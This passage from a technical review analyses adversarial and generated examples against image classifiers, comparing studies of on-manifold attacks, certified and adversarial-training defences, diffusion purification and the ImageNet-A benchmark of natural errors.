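Their experiments also suggest that the conflict can depend on how much data is available. On FONTS, adversarial training with PGD needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. They attribute this to the network having to learn about off-manifold noise as well as letters.

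It is less clear that more data would close the accuracy gap for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the most robust RobustBench model is about six percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, even though some robust models were trained on huge sets of generated images.

### Many small steps in latent space

Song and colleagues explain on-manifold examples with the reasoning behind the fast gradient sign method, which is that many tiny changes add up. They apply this reasoning to latent variables instead of pixels.

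Let a generator g produce the image from a latent vector z of m numbers and a class y, and let s be the classifier's score. If the score is nearly linear in the latent numbers, s(g(z, y)) ≈ w_g·z + b_g, then changing each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With weights of about 1, the total is εm. The argument makes four assumptions:

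- The generator is ideal, so every latent vector gives an image of the requested class.
- The classifier is right at every starting vector.
- The score is nearly linear in the latent numbers.
- m is large.

Taken literally, the second assumption rules out the conclusion, because the altered latent vector could itself have been a starting vector, and the classifier would then be correct on it too. The argument works if the classifier is correct on almost every starting vector rather than all of them.

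For example, let m be 100, let every weight be 1, and draw the latent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of the images, the average score must be 2.33 standard deviations above zero, or 23.3. Changing each latent number by just over 0.23 is enough to fool the classifier on an average image. This change has a length of about 2.33, compared with about 10 for a typical latent vector.

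Errors can lie close to typical latent vectors even without linearity. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a set of latent vectors has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the vectors within a distance t of it have probability at least Φ(a + t). If 1% of a generator's images are errors, a is −2.33, so at least half of all latent vectors lie within 2.33 of an error, whatever the shape of the set of errors. With one error in a million images, the distance is still only 4.75. This gives one reason for the link that Stutz and colleagues found, because most latent vectors can be far from an error only if errors are rare.

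Real generators sometimes produce an image of the wrong class. Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is still more likely to be wrong, because a generator turns few numbers into many and a classifier does the reverse. For a random linear map with independent weights, they prove an upper limit on the average change per output. This limit falls as the number of outputs grows and rises as the number of inputs grows. They then assume that trained networks behave similarly. The argument can fail badly for a single class, as it did for the generated 1s in their human study.

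### A limit on every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the isoperimetric inequality to limit how stable any classifier can be. They assume that each image is g(z), where z is a vector of d standard normal numbers and g is a smooth generator. Smooth here means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance r, while staying in the generator's range, is at least

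1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(r/L)²/2)

For r = 2L, this is about 83%. Suppose L is 1 and the images are scaled to have the same average length as the latent vectors, roughly √d. Then 83% of images change label within a fifth of the typical image length if there are 100 latent numbers, and within a fiftieth if there are 10,000.

The bound counts every change of label, including correct ones, so it applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes. It also applies to human vision. If natural images came from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional, most of them would be close to an image that people would label differently. So if only large changes can alter what people see, the process that produces natural images must vary in fewer ways or make jumps, as a generator with a separate function for each class does.

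Fawzi and colleagues do not settle which of these is true. At 100 latent numbers, the limit is loose enough to be consistent with robust human vision. The theorem also measures the length of a change, not how visible it is, and a change concentrated in one stroke of a digit may be easier to see than faint noise of the same length.

The bound was tested on CIFAR-10 using a GAN with 100 latent dimensions. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change label, as a percentage of the average image norm.

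| Classifier | Test error | Within the generator's range | In any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |
| Theoretical upper limit | n/a | 10% | 10% |

Adversarial training made the distance in any direction ten times as large, but the distance within the generator's range only 1.4 times as large. This resembles removing most of the weight on u in the two-number example. The theoretical limit is at least twelve times as large as any measured distance, so the generator's smoothness alone cannot explain why these classifiers are so easy to fool.

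Fawzi and colleagues also describe how to remove much of the off-manifold fault. Their modified classifier finds the generated image closest to the input, then returns the original classifier's label for that image. Suppose a change of length r gives a generated image a new label under the modified classifier. The generated image closest to the changed input is at most r from that input, and so at most 2r from the original image. The modified classifier is therefore at least half as robust to changes in any direction as the original classifier is to changes within the generator's range. In the two-number example, with a generator that draws every point on the line, the method ignores u but does not correct the threshold.

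### The true manifold is unknown

Except on FONTS, these measurements depend on an approximation of the manifold. Nobody knows the exact manifold of handwritten digits or photographs, so "on-manifold" usually means "in the range of the generator used". That range may include images unlike any real ones and leave out unusual real ones.

A small error in the generator can make one fault look like the other. Suppose that in the two-number example a generator draws (z, −0.15z) instead of (z, 0). At z = 2 its output is only 0.3 from the real input, but the score is 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, so the classifier outputs "negative", as it does for every generated input with z above zero. A researcher who trusted the generator would report a serious on-manifold weakness, when the real cause is the weight on u. The faint perturbations that Collins and colleagues found hidden in guided diffusion images may be an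 example of this.

*Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (2025) defines a generator's artefact as the difference between a generated image and the closest point on the manifold of real images. It treats these artefacts as consistent enough to identify the generator. If so, they could partly cause a classifier's errors on generated images.

*When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data* (2025) derives conditions under which a generative model with errors still produces samples on the manifold where real data lie. Roughly, the directions in which the model's errors grow most must run along the manifold. Such a model may produce some kinds of image too often without producing impossible ones.

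Another approach is to make a dataset that fits the generator. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) trained a StyleGAN on ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, then replaced each photograph with the StyleGAN's closest reproduction, so every image in the new dataset is exactly on a known manifold. The drawback is that results on this dataset apply to the StyleGAN's versions of the photographs rather than the photographs themselves.

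The problem remains in recent work. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) approximates the manifold with class-specific generators, which it applies to a network's internal features instead of to image pixels.

### Two approximations compared

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, approximated the manifold in two ways. One used a class-conditional generator, and they ran the attack by applying PGD to its latent vectors. The table shows accuracy after four kinds of training.

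| Dataset and training | Clean images | Under PGD | Under latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, with PGD examples | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST, with latent examples | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST, with both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, with PGD examples | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
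| CIFAR-10, with latent examples | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10, with both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other, as the two-number example would suggest. Training against both protected against each attack about as well as training against that attack alone. Stutz and colleagues had found that latent training improved accuracy on clean images, but here it raised that accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10% on ImageNet and lowered it by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10. A poor generator could explain the drop, since Stutz and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the generator's quality.

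Xiao, Yang and colleagues also conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger. Their table does not fully support this, because PGD did more damage to the ordinary MNIST network. The comparison also depends on the limit set for each attack, and the two limits have different units. On MNIST, PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3, while the latent attack had a limit of 1. The researchers chose the latent limit by looking at the quality of the generated images.

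Their second approximation, which needs no generator, restricts small l-2 perturbations to the directions in which the training images of each class vary most. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network kept 12% accuracy when the attack could use only the 500 directions with the most variation, and 22% with only the 500 with the least. With all 3,072 directions, accuracy fell to about 5%. So even small perturbations can work well in directions where real images vary. The resulting images are not necessarily realistic, because adding a little of a common direction to a photograph may produce only a faint blur.

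For a simplified model in which each class has a normal distribution, they also worked out what adversarial training does. It acts as if the data varied more than they really do, multiplying the variance λ in each direction by

1/2 + 1/(Kλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Kλ))

K is larger for weaker attacks. With K = 10, a direction with variance 1 gets a factor of about 1.2, and one with variance 0.01 gets a factor of about 13.7. Adversarial training therefore prepares the classifier mainly for changes in directions where real data vary little. When the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, latent training uses the same factor for every direction along it.

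### How much of image space does a class fill?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the regions of input space that a classifier assigns to each class, instead of a generator's range. A class's region contains every input to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. They sampled each region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 90%.

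They then measured how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is the square of the summed variances in all directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 6²/18, or 2. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class had a ratio of about 10, while the region that an ordinary network assigned to one class had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, the ratio was about 20 for photographs and over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for the network's region. People would see most of the sampled inputs as noise.

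Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of image space that every photograph lies close to the region of every class. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that were more accurate under attack had regions of lower dimension. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. In one of them, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had ratios between 80 and 140, and some random samples from those regions looked like the animals.

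They conclude that adversarial examples will persist until these regions have about as few dimensions as human concepts. The correlation is good evidence that dimension and robustness are related, but a region can have many dimensions without being fragile. In the two-number example, the rule z > 0 labels half the plane positive, although real data lie on a line, and no change to u affects the label. The modified classifier of Fawzi and colleagues labels even pure noise, so its regions also fill the image space, yet it keeps at least half of the original's robustness within the generator's range. Adversarial training may cause both the lower dimension and the greater robustness.

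Salvatore and colleagues accept that leaving the manifold does not explain all adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues found some on the manifold. The measurements by Salvatore and colleagues mostly concern inputs that look like noise. A network could confine "deer" and "horse" to about 20 dimensions each and still misplace the boundary between them, so that it misclassified some ordinary photographs of deer.

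## Do defences against small perturbations stop generated examples?

A defence against norm-bounded perturbations protects a small region around each image, and a newly generated image usually lies outside the regions around all the test images. In 2018, Song and colleagues used their GAN search to attack networks defended in this way, including two with certified defences for MNIST. The certificates guarantee that perturbations within an l-infinity limit of 0.1 can fool Raghunathan and colleagues' network on at most 35.0% of the images and Kolter and Wong's on at most 5.8%. The generated images had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% against these networks, respectively.

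### Why this breaks no certificate

The certificate for a handwritten 5 covers only images in which every pixel is within 0.1 of that particular 5. A newly drawn 5 has its strokes in slightly different places, so some pixels differ by nearly 1, and the certificate does not apply to it. Song and colleagues also note that the defence is not broken, because they allow the attacker to do more. A new certificate for the generated image wouldn't help, since it would only guarantee the same wrong answer for nearby images.

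PGD also defeats these defences when its perturbations exceed the certified limit. It fooled Raghunathan's network on 86.0% of images at ε = 0.31, and Kolter and Wong's on 83.5% at ε = 0.2.

Song and colleagues then attacked three adversarially trained networks, making 100 images for each pair of true and wrong classes. The goal for PGD was easier because any error counted as a success. Its perturbations were limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets.

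| Network's task | Accuracy on clean images | PGD success | Generated images, success | Generated images with added noise, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Faces, male or female | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The MNIST network's success rates for PGD and for generated images measure different things, so they don't show that it is eight times as vulnerable to generated images. PGD's rate is the share of test images on which the attack works. The rate for generated images is the share of misclassified images that kept their intended label. Suppose a network misreads one generated digit in 10,000, and the search continues until it has 1,000 such errors. If people confirm the intended label for 852 of them, the success rate is 85.2%, but a network that misreads one digit in ten could get the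 same rate.

The results therefore show that a search can find real errors that defended networks make on generated images, but not that adversarial training had no effect. Measuring its effect would require comparing how many random starting vectors lead to a confirmed error within a fixed number of steps for a defended network and an ordinary one.

### Weak transfer between digit classifiers

If the generated digits were simply hard to read, other classifiers should fail on them too. Song and colleagues took the images that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network, removed those that human raters had rejected, and tested five other networks on the rest. The table lists the share each network got wrong.

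| Network | Ordinary test digits | Generated digits | Generated digits with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, ordinary training | 0.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.7% | 7.3% | 26.2% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.6% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| Raghunathan's certified network | 4.2% | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Kolter and Wong's certified network | 1.8% | 15.7% | 37.0% |

Without added noise, the error rates were about five to ten times those on ordinary digits, so the images are somewhat harder to classify. But the network with the same design and ordinary training classified 95% of them correctly, and most of the errors were specific to the attacked network.

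The certified networks did worst on the images without noise, even though they had the strongest guarantees. They were also less accurate on ordinary digits, and a guarantee of stability near known images does not help a network recognise unfamiliar handwriting.

Adding noise made the images transfer better to every network except Raghunathan's. The noise changed each pixel by up to 0.3, which makes it a norm-bounded perturbation three times as large as the certified limit. Much of the transfer in the last column may therefore come from this older kind of attack.

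### How much do diffusion images transfer?

NatADiff's images transferred far more often. Collins and colleagues used the gradients of a surrogate model to generate 2,000 of them in each experiment, then tested them on nine classifiers. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a wrong class similar to the true one, the classifiers got 68.2% of the images wrong on average, compared with 17.6% for PGD.

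Both averages include the ResNet-50 itself, which nearly always fails. The table separates it from the other eight classifiers, two of which had adversarial training.

| Images | Error of ResNet-50 | Mean error of the other eight | Mean error of the two with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Plain guidance, random wrong class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 32.5% |
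| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 57.1% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

Removing the surrogate increases the contrast with PGD. PGD's perturbations barely transfer to the other classifiers, whose error rate is only 1.6 percentage points higher on these images than on unaltered photographs.

Unaltered photographs are a poor baseline for NatADiff, though, because Stable Diffusion generates its images from scratch, and classifiers make many errors even on Stable Diffusion images not designed to be adversarial. Collins and colleagues give no error rate for such images, but it was probably around 30%. Dünkel and colleagues, for example, found that ResNet-50 misclassified 32% of plain Stable Diffusion images of 100 ImageNet classes.

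Plain guidance gives a second estimate because it leaves the picture almost unchanged. With a random wrong class as the target, classifiers other than the surrogate misclassified 31% to 35% of these images on average, whichever of three surrogates supplied the gradient. The rate would probably vary more if the attack itself were transferring. In a small test of NatADiff with very weak guidance, the surrogate, ViT-H, misclassified 30% of 50 images, and the average over all nine classifiers was 29%. The gradient seems to have had almost no effect even on ViT-H, so most of these errors probably had another cause.

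About half of NatADiff's 64% may therefore be ordinary error on generated pictures. Part of the rest could come from images that no longer show the intended object. Collins and colleagues had 22 people judge 60 images made to fool ResNet-50. People saw the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7%, and neither in 2%. The study covered only 148 easily recognised classes. An attack that aims for a similar class may swap one breed of dog for another, and most people couldn't tell whether the image still showed the intended breed.

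Subtracting both leaves roughly 20 to 30 percentage points of real transfer. This estimate is crude, because some plain Stable Diffusion images also show the wrong object, but it is many times PGD's 1.6 points. A test on generated images of cat and dog breeds supports the estimate. NatADiff roughly doubled the error there, as it did on ImageNet. Two classifiers got 37.3% and 35.7% of its similar-class images wrong, compared with 17.3% and 19.5% of images made by plain guidance with a random class.

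### Does adversarial training help at all?

Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training offered no meaningful protection against NatADiff, because the two adversarially trained networks failed about as often as the others. Both networks come from a competition whose report appeared in 2018, so they are weak evidence about later defences. The test also measured only transfer, and the attack never used a defended network's gradients, so the result doesn't show how hard such a network is to attack directly.

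Fazlija and colleagues made the images for their human study by directly attacking a ResNet-50 from 2020, which RobustBench ranked as the most robust network of that design against l-infinity changes of 4/255. The table shows their success rates next to those that Collins and colleagues measured on an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
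| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 92.5% | 45.2% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | Not tested | 8.1% |
| NCF (recolouring) | 74.8% | 92.2% |
| cAdv (recolouring) | Not tested | 30.8% |
| SemAdv (colour shift) | Not tested | 14.2% |

DiffAttack and ACA succeeded about half as often against the defended network. DiffAttack's drop makes sense because its results stay close to the original photograph, and training against small perturbations may cover part of the change. NCF can repaint the whole picture, which is far outside anything the network trained on, and its success rate was higher. But people found NCF's changes the easiest to see, so it would be of little use to an attacker who has to avoid notice.

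The two columns come from different studies, and Fazlija and colleagues used photographs that are harder to attack. They also used settings the attacks' designers chose for ordinary networks, and an attacker who tuned those settings to the defended network might do better. Running the same attacks on the same photographs against both networks would show how much adversarial training helps. Until then, the claim that it gives no protection against generated examples looks too strong.

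Even so, the protection seems to depend heavily on the attack. CIFAR-10 measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest that it is much weaker against perturbations within a generator's range than against those in pixel space.

### Training on generated images

If training on small perturbations protects mainly against small perturbations, one could train on generated images instead. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, did this with their StyleGAN attack. The method repeats these steps throughout training:

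1. Generate a picture from random style and noise variables.
2. Choose a small group of neighbouring layers and change their variables until the classifier makes an error.
3. Discard the picture if this takes more than ten steps, since long searches tend to produce unrealistic images.
4. Train the classifier on equal numbers of clean and altered pictures.

Changing different groups of layers gives the classifier both coarse and fine changes to learn from. The altered pictures must also keep their labels. Poursaeed and colleagues had three people label each of 4,800 altered pictures, and the majority agreed with the intended label 99.2% of the time.

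They then tested several defended networks on photographs of ten kinds of scene. All but the first network in the table were trained against one of the older attacks. A spatial attack moves pixels around, and a perceptual attack limits the change by a distance computed from a neural network's features. The table entries are accuracies.

| Trained on | Clean images | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
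|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attack | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

An ordinary network had 88.9% accuracy on clean images and 0% under the StyleGAN attack. Training on PGD examples raised accuracy under the attack to only 6.3%. Fazlija and colleagues' results suggest much greater protection against DiffAttack and ACA.

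Training on StyleGAN images gave useful protection against all four attacks that the network had not seen, with an average accuracy of 42.1%. Perceptual training did nearly as well on the three attacks that neither network had trained on (PGD, spatial and recolouring), averaging 43.0% compared with 46.5% for StyleGAN training. StyleGAN training had a clearer advantage on clean images, where it raised accuracy slightly while perceptual training lowered it by more than 16 points.

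The 78.4% comes from an easier test, because its images were made with the same generator and kind of attack as the training images. All four unseen attacks alter an existing picture. Poursaeed and colleagues did not test the network on images from a different generator, such as a diffusion model, so it may have learned to handle StyleGAN's changes specifically.

A classifier of cats and cars, trained on one collection of photographs, improved in accuracy from 94.2% to 94.7% on that collection. On ImageNet photographs, used to test a change of data source, it improved from 91.4% to 92.0%. Both gains are small.

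#### When the generated labels are wrong

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained networks on examples made with Song and colleagues' method. Accuracy on such examples rose from 12.8% to 84.5% for digits, with similar gains for house numbers and faces. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points, whereas training on StyleGAN examples had raised it.

They attribute the drop partly to requiring two classifiers to disagree about each image, which lowers image quality. This can't be the whole explanation if they kept the original settings, because those gave the second classifier no weight in the search for digits. Wrong labels are another likely cause, since training on a generated 7 labelled "1" teaches the network an error. In the human study by Song and colleagues, raters rejected the intended label for roughly 9% to 16% of the images, compared with under 1% for the StyleGAN images.

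#### The StyleGAN attack against randomised smoothing

Certified defences also lost accuracy on StyleGAN images. Poursaeed and colleagues tested 800 altered images on a ResNet-50 that used randomised smoothing, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on images with altered noise variables and 21.7% on images with altered style variables. Style changes, which lowered accuracy more, are usually larger in pixel space than noise changes. As with the MNIST certificates, these results do not contradict the guarantee, which covers only changes of limited l-2 size.

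### Training on pixel and latent attacks together

Training on StyleGAN images gave 39.4% accuracy under PGD, but latent training gave no protection against PGD in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Xiao, Yang and colleagues. One possible reason is that StyleGAN has separate noise variables that alter fine detail across the whole image, so training on them partly resembles training on small perturbations. The two studies also used different images and may have used PGD at different strengths.

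Training on both kinds of attack, which *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* proposed in 2020, avoids relying on this side effect. In the later experiments by Xiao, Yang and colleagues, it worked about as well against each attack as training on that attack alone, but it lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images by more than 12 points.

Those two tests used the same two kinds of attack as the training, so they can't show how well the network would classify recoloured photographs or images from a new generator. Each kind of training protected poorly against the other attack, so protection against a third kind seems doubtful without a test.

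### Purification by diffusion

Purification cleans the input without changing the classifier. DiffPure, a 2022 method, adds enough random noise to hide an image's fine detail but not its main content, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. If an attacker has raised a pixel by 0.02 and the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the attacker's change is a tenth the size of the typical random one, and the diffusion model is unlikely to restore it. A visible object survives because the model can still detect it through the noise.

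This defence should remove a norm-bounded perturbation but leave any misleading content in the picture. Collins and colleagues tested it on images that various attacks had made against ResNet-50. The table lists error rates, with averages for the eight classifiers whose gradients the attacks did not use.

| Attack | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | Other eight, before | Other eight, after |
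|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 22.4% |
| Plain guidance, random wrong class | 99.6% | 35.0% | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| NCF | 74.8% | 68.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 71.3% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

After purification, ResNet-50 did no worse on the PGD images than the classifiers that PGD had never targeted, so purification seems to have removed the perturbation completely. The same is true of images made by plain guidance with a random wrong class. This is good evidence for Collins and colleagues' claim that such guidance mostly hides a small perturbation in an ordinary generated picture. It also supports a baseline error of about 30% to 35% for Stable Diffusion images.

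After purification, NatADiff's images lost much of their extra effect on ResNet-50, which suggests that they too contained some removable noise. Their effect on the other classifiers hardly changed when the wrong class was random, and fell by only five points when it was similar to the true class. This is consistent with visible content misleading those classifiers, since purification would leave such content in place.

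Purification can also cause errors. The other eight classifiers got 7.3% of the PGD images wrong before purification and 22.4% after, so the cleaning damaged many pictures they could previously recognise. The damage was worst for NCF, where their average error almost doubled. Collins and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model has trouble reconstructing pictures with such improbable colours.

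DiffPure is not trained on attack examples, so all of these attacks were new to it. But none of them was designed to get past it. An attacker who knew about the purifier could search for images that still fool the classifier after cleaning, and the search would probably find changes in content more often than faint noise.

### Voting over new views

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adapts randomised smoothing by replacing its noisy copies with generated views of the same object from other angles. The images are radar images of military vehicles. How a vehicle looks in them depends strongly on the direction of the radar, which the system records for every image.

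The method takes the image, which an attacker may have altered, and picks a random viewing direction and elevation from those in the training data. A generative model builds a rough three-dimensional representation of the scene, then uses diffusion to produce the radar image expected from the new angle. The classifier labels that image. The method repeats this up to ten times and returns the most common label. The shape of the vehicle should appear in all the generated views, but a perturbation that works from one angle is unlikely to reappear in all of them.

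Brignac and colleagues tested this on ten classes of ground vehicle. Two of their attacks, OTSA and SMGAA, add or alter radar-reflecting bright points in physically possible ways. The table compares accuracy with no defence, with randomised smoothing at the noise level that performed best on clean images, and with a vote over ten generated views.

| Images | No defence | Randomised smoothing | Ten generated views |
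|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.0% | 59.6% | 95.5% |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| OTSA, one reflecting point | 59.2% | 62.9% | 90.9% |
| OTSA, three reflecting points | 30.5% | 27.6% | 85.6% |
| SMGAA, one reflecting point | 53.9% | 60.3% | 91.6% |

The gains under attack are very large. On unattacked images, randomised smoothing with little noise was more accurate, though heavier noise cut its accuracy below 30%. Generating the views also takes more computing than adding noise, and Brignac and colleagues give no certificate for the result.

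The first row may matter most for natural errors. Voting over generated views reduced the error on unaltered images from 10.0% to 5.3%, so nearly half of the original errors may have depended on the viewing angle. The method could correct some mistakes that involve no perturbation. It is less likely to help when a classifier misclassifies the vehicle from every angle, because the vote would produce the same error.

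As with DiffPure, the defence was not trained on any of these attacks, but the attacks were not designed to overcome it. Brignac and colleagues leave attackers who know about the view generator to future work. They also did not test images of vehicles that a generative model had made to fool the classifier. For photographs, a similar defence would need a generator that can change the viewpoint without changing the object, usually without knowing the camera's position.

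## Do generated failures match the errors classifiers make on real images?

Generated adversarial examples come from a deliberate search for failures, so they may have little in common with the photographs a classifier gets wrong in ordinary use. One way to check is to compare them with a collection of real mistakes. The best known is ImageNet-A, 7,500 unmodified photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues gathered because image classifiers fail on them.

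### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They wanted blatant errors, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, and not mix-ups between Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They then took four steps:

1. *Download.* They collected photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, using the labels and tags that users had added.
2. *Filter by error.* Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each photograph. If any crop got the right label, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they discarded the photograph.
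3. *Vary the errors.* Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common, so they kept at most 15 photographs of each.
4. *Check by eye.* Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear photographs that showed only one of them.

For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The error filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80.

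Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes right. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used in the filtering, got about 2%. The table shows what improved accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.68% |
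| ResNet-50, trained on images with patches swapped between them | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as much data | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned internal blocks (Res2Net) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Adversarial training against norm-bounded perturbations did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-A. Redesigning the network helped more than adding data. After further training on 80% of ImageNet-A, accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%, so the photographs don't seem to share one simple pattern that a network can learn from a few thousand examples.

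### Background, colour and texture

After looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that many errors arise because networks associate an object with things that often appear near it. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. This fits their training, which attaches a label to the whole image, including its background.

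Other errors seemed to come from colour, texture or simple shapes. Networks confused digital clocks with keyboards, and thin radiating lines with harvestmen, which are long-legged relatives of spiders. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the prediction changed to a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Most of this evidence consists of examples and heatmaps, which show what parts of an image a network's prediction is sensitive to, but not what would happen if the background changed. In one case, Hendrycks and colleagues altered the colours of a photograph that a network had confidently mislabelled as a banana, and this corrected the error. The experiments that edited backgrounds, such as those of Prabhu and colleagues, are stronger evidence that context causes errors, but they don't show what share of ImageNet-A's errors context explains.

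### Does filtering against one model distort the set?

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, so a model's score on it may reflect similarity to ResNet-50 as well as robustness. Suppose two networks each misclassify 10% of the candidate photographs, and 60% of their errors are the same. On a set built from the first network's errors, the first network scores 0% and the second scores 40%, although they are equally accurate on the full set of candidates. This effect may explain part of the transformer's lead over the ResNets.

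The objection applies less to the claim that networks share weaknesses. If DenseNet-121's errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would have classified most of the photographs in ImageNet-A correctly. Every network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did far worse on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. The set is therefore good evidence that networks share errors, but it is less reliable for ranking designs.

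The 98% figure is also not the share of real photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Only 11% of the dragonfly photographs passed the error filter, and some of those may have been mislabeled by users or shown a dragonfly too small to see.

### The 2026 audit

Newer models do better. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. To classify an image, such a model compares it with phrases like "a photo of a dragonfly" and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

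The robust CLIP group, which consists of CLIP models with extra adversarial training, scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, above DeiT-base's 28.2%. Ordinary CLIP scored higher, and the SigLIP2 models were the most robust overall, so the best models of 2025 and 2026 can do much better than 34%. These models were trained on data from the web, which is also the source of ImageNet-A, so they may have seen some of the same photographs in training.

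Robust CLIP did about as well as ordinary CLIP on normal ImageNet photographs, so a general loss of accuracy doesn't fully explain its lower score on ImageNet-A. Jia and colleagues conclude that training against synthetic perturbations can make natural errors worse. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had also shown a drop years earlier, though a much smaller one.

### How close are generated examples to ImageNet-A?

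Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to imitate natural errors by adding features of a wrong class to a generated picture. They measured the resemblance with the Fréchet inception distance. The table lists the results for attacks on ResNet-50, starting with the closest to ImageNet-A. The inception score is high when a classifier called Inception makes confident predictions that vary from image to image.

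| Images | Distance to ImageNet-A | Distance to ordinary ImageNet | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 76.8 | 64.1 | 26.8 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 77.3 | 66.5 | 26.0 |
| ACA | 77.9 | 65.0 | 23.9 |
| NCF | 85.5 | 69.7 | 30.4 |
| Plain guidance, random wrong class | 92.4 | 48.9 | 38.3 |
| Plain guidance, similar wrong class | 92.7 | 50.2 | 38.5 |
| Unaltered photographs | 94.7 | 58.0 | 55.0 |
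| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 95.9 | 51.4 | 43.2 |

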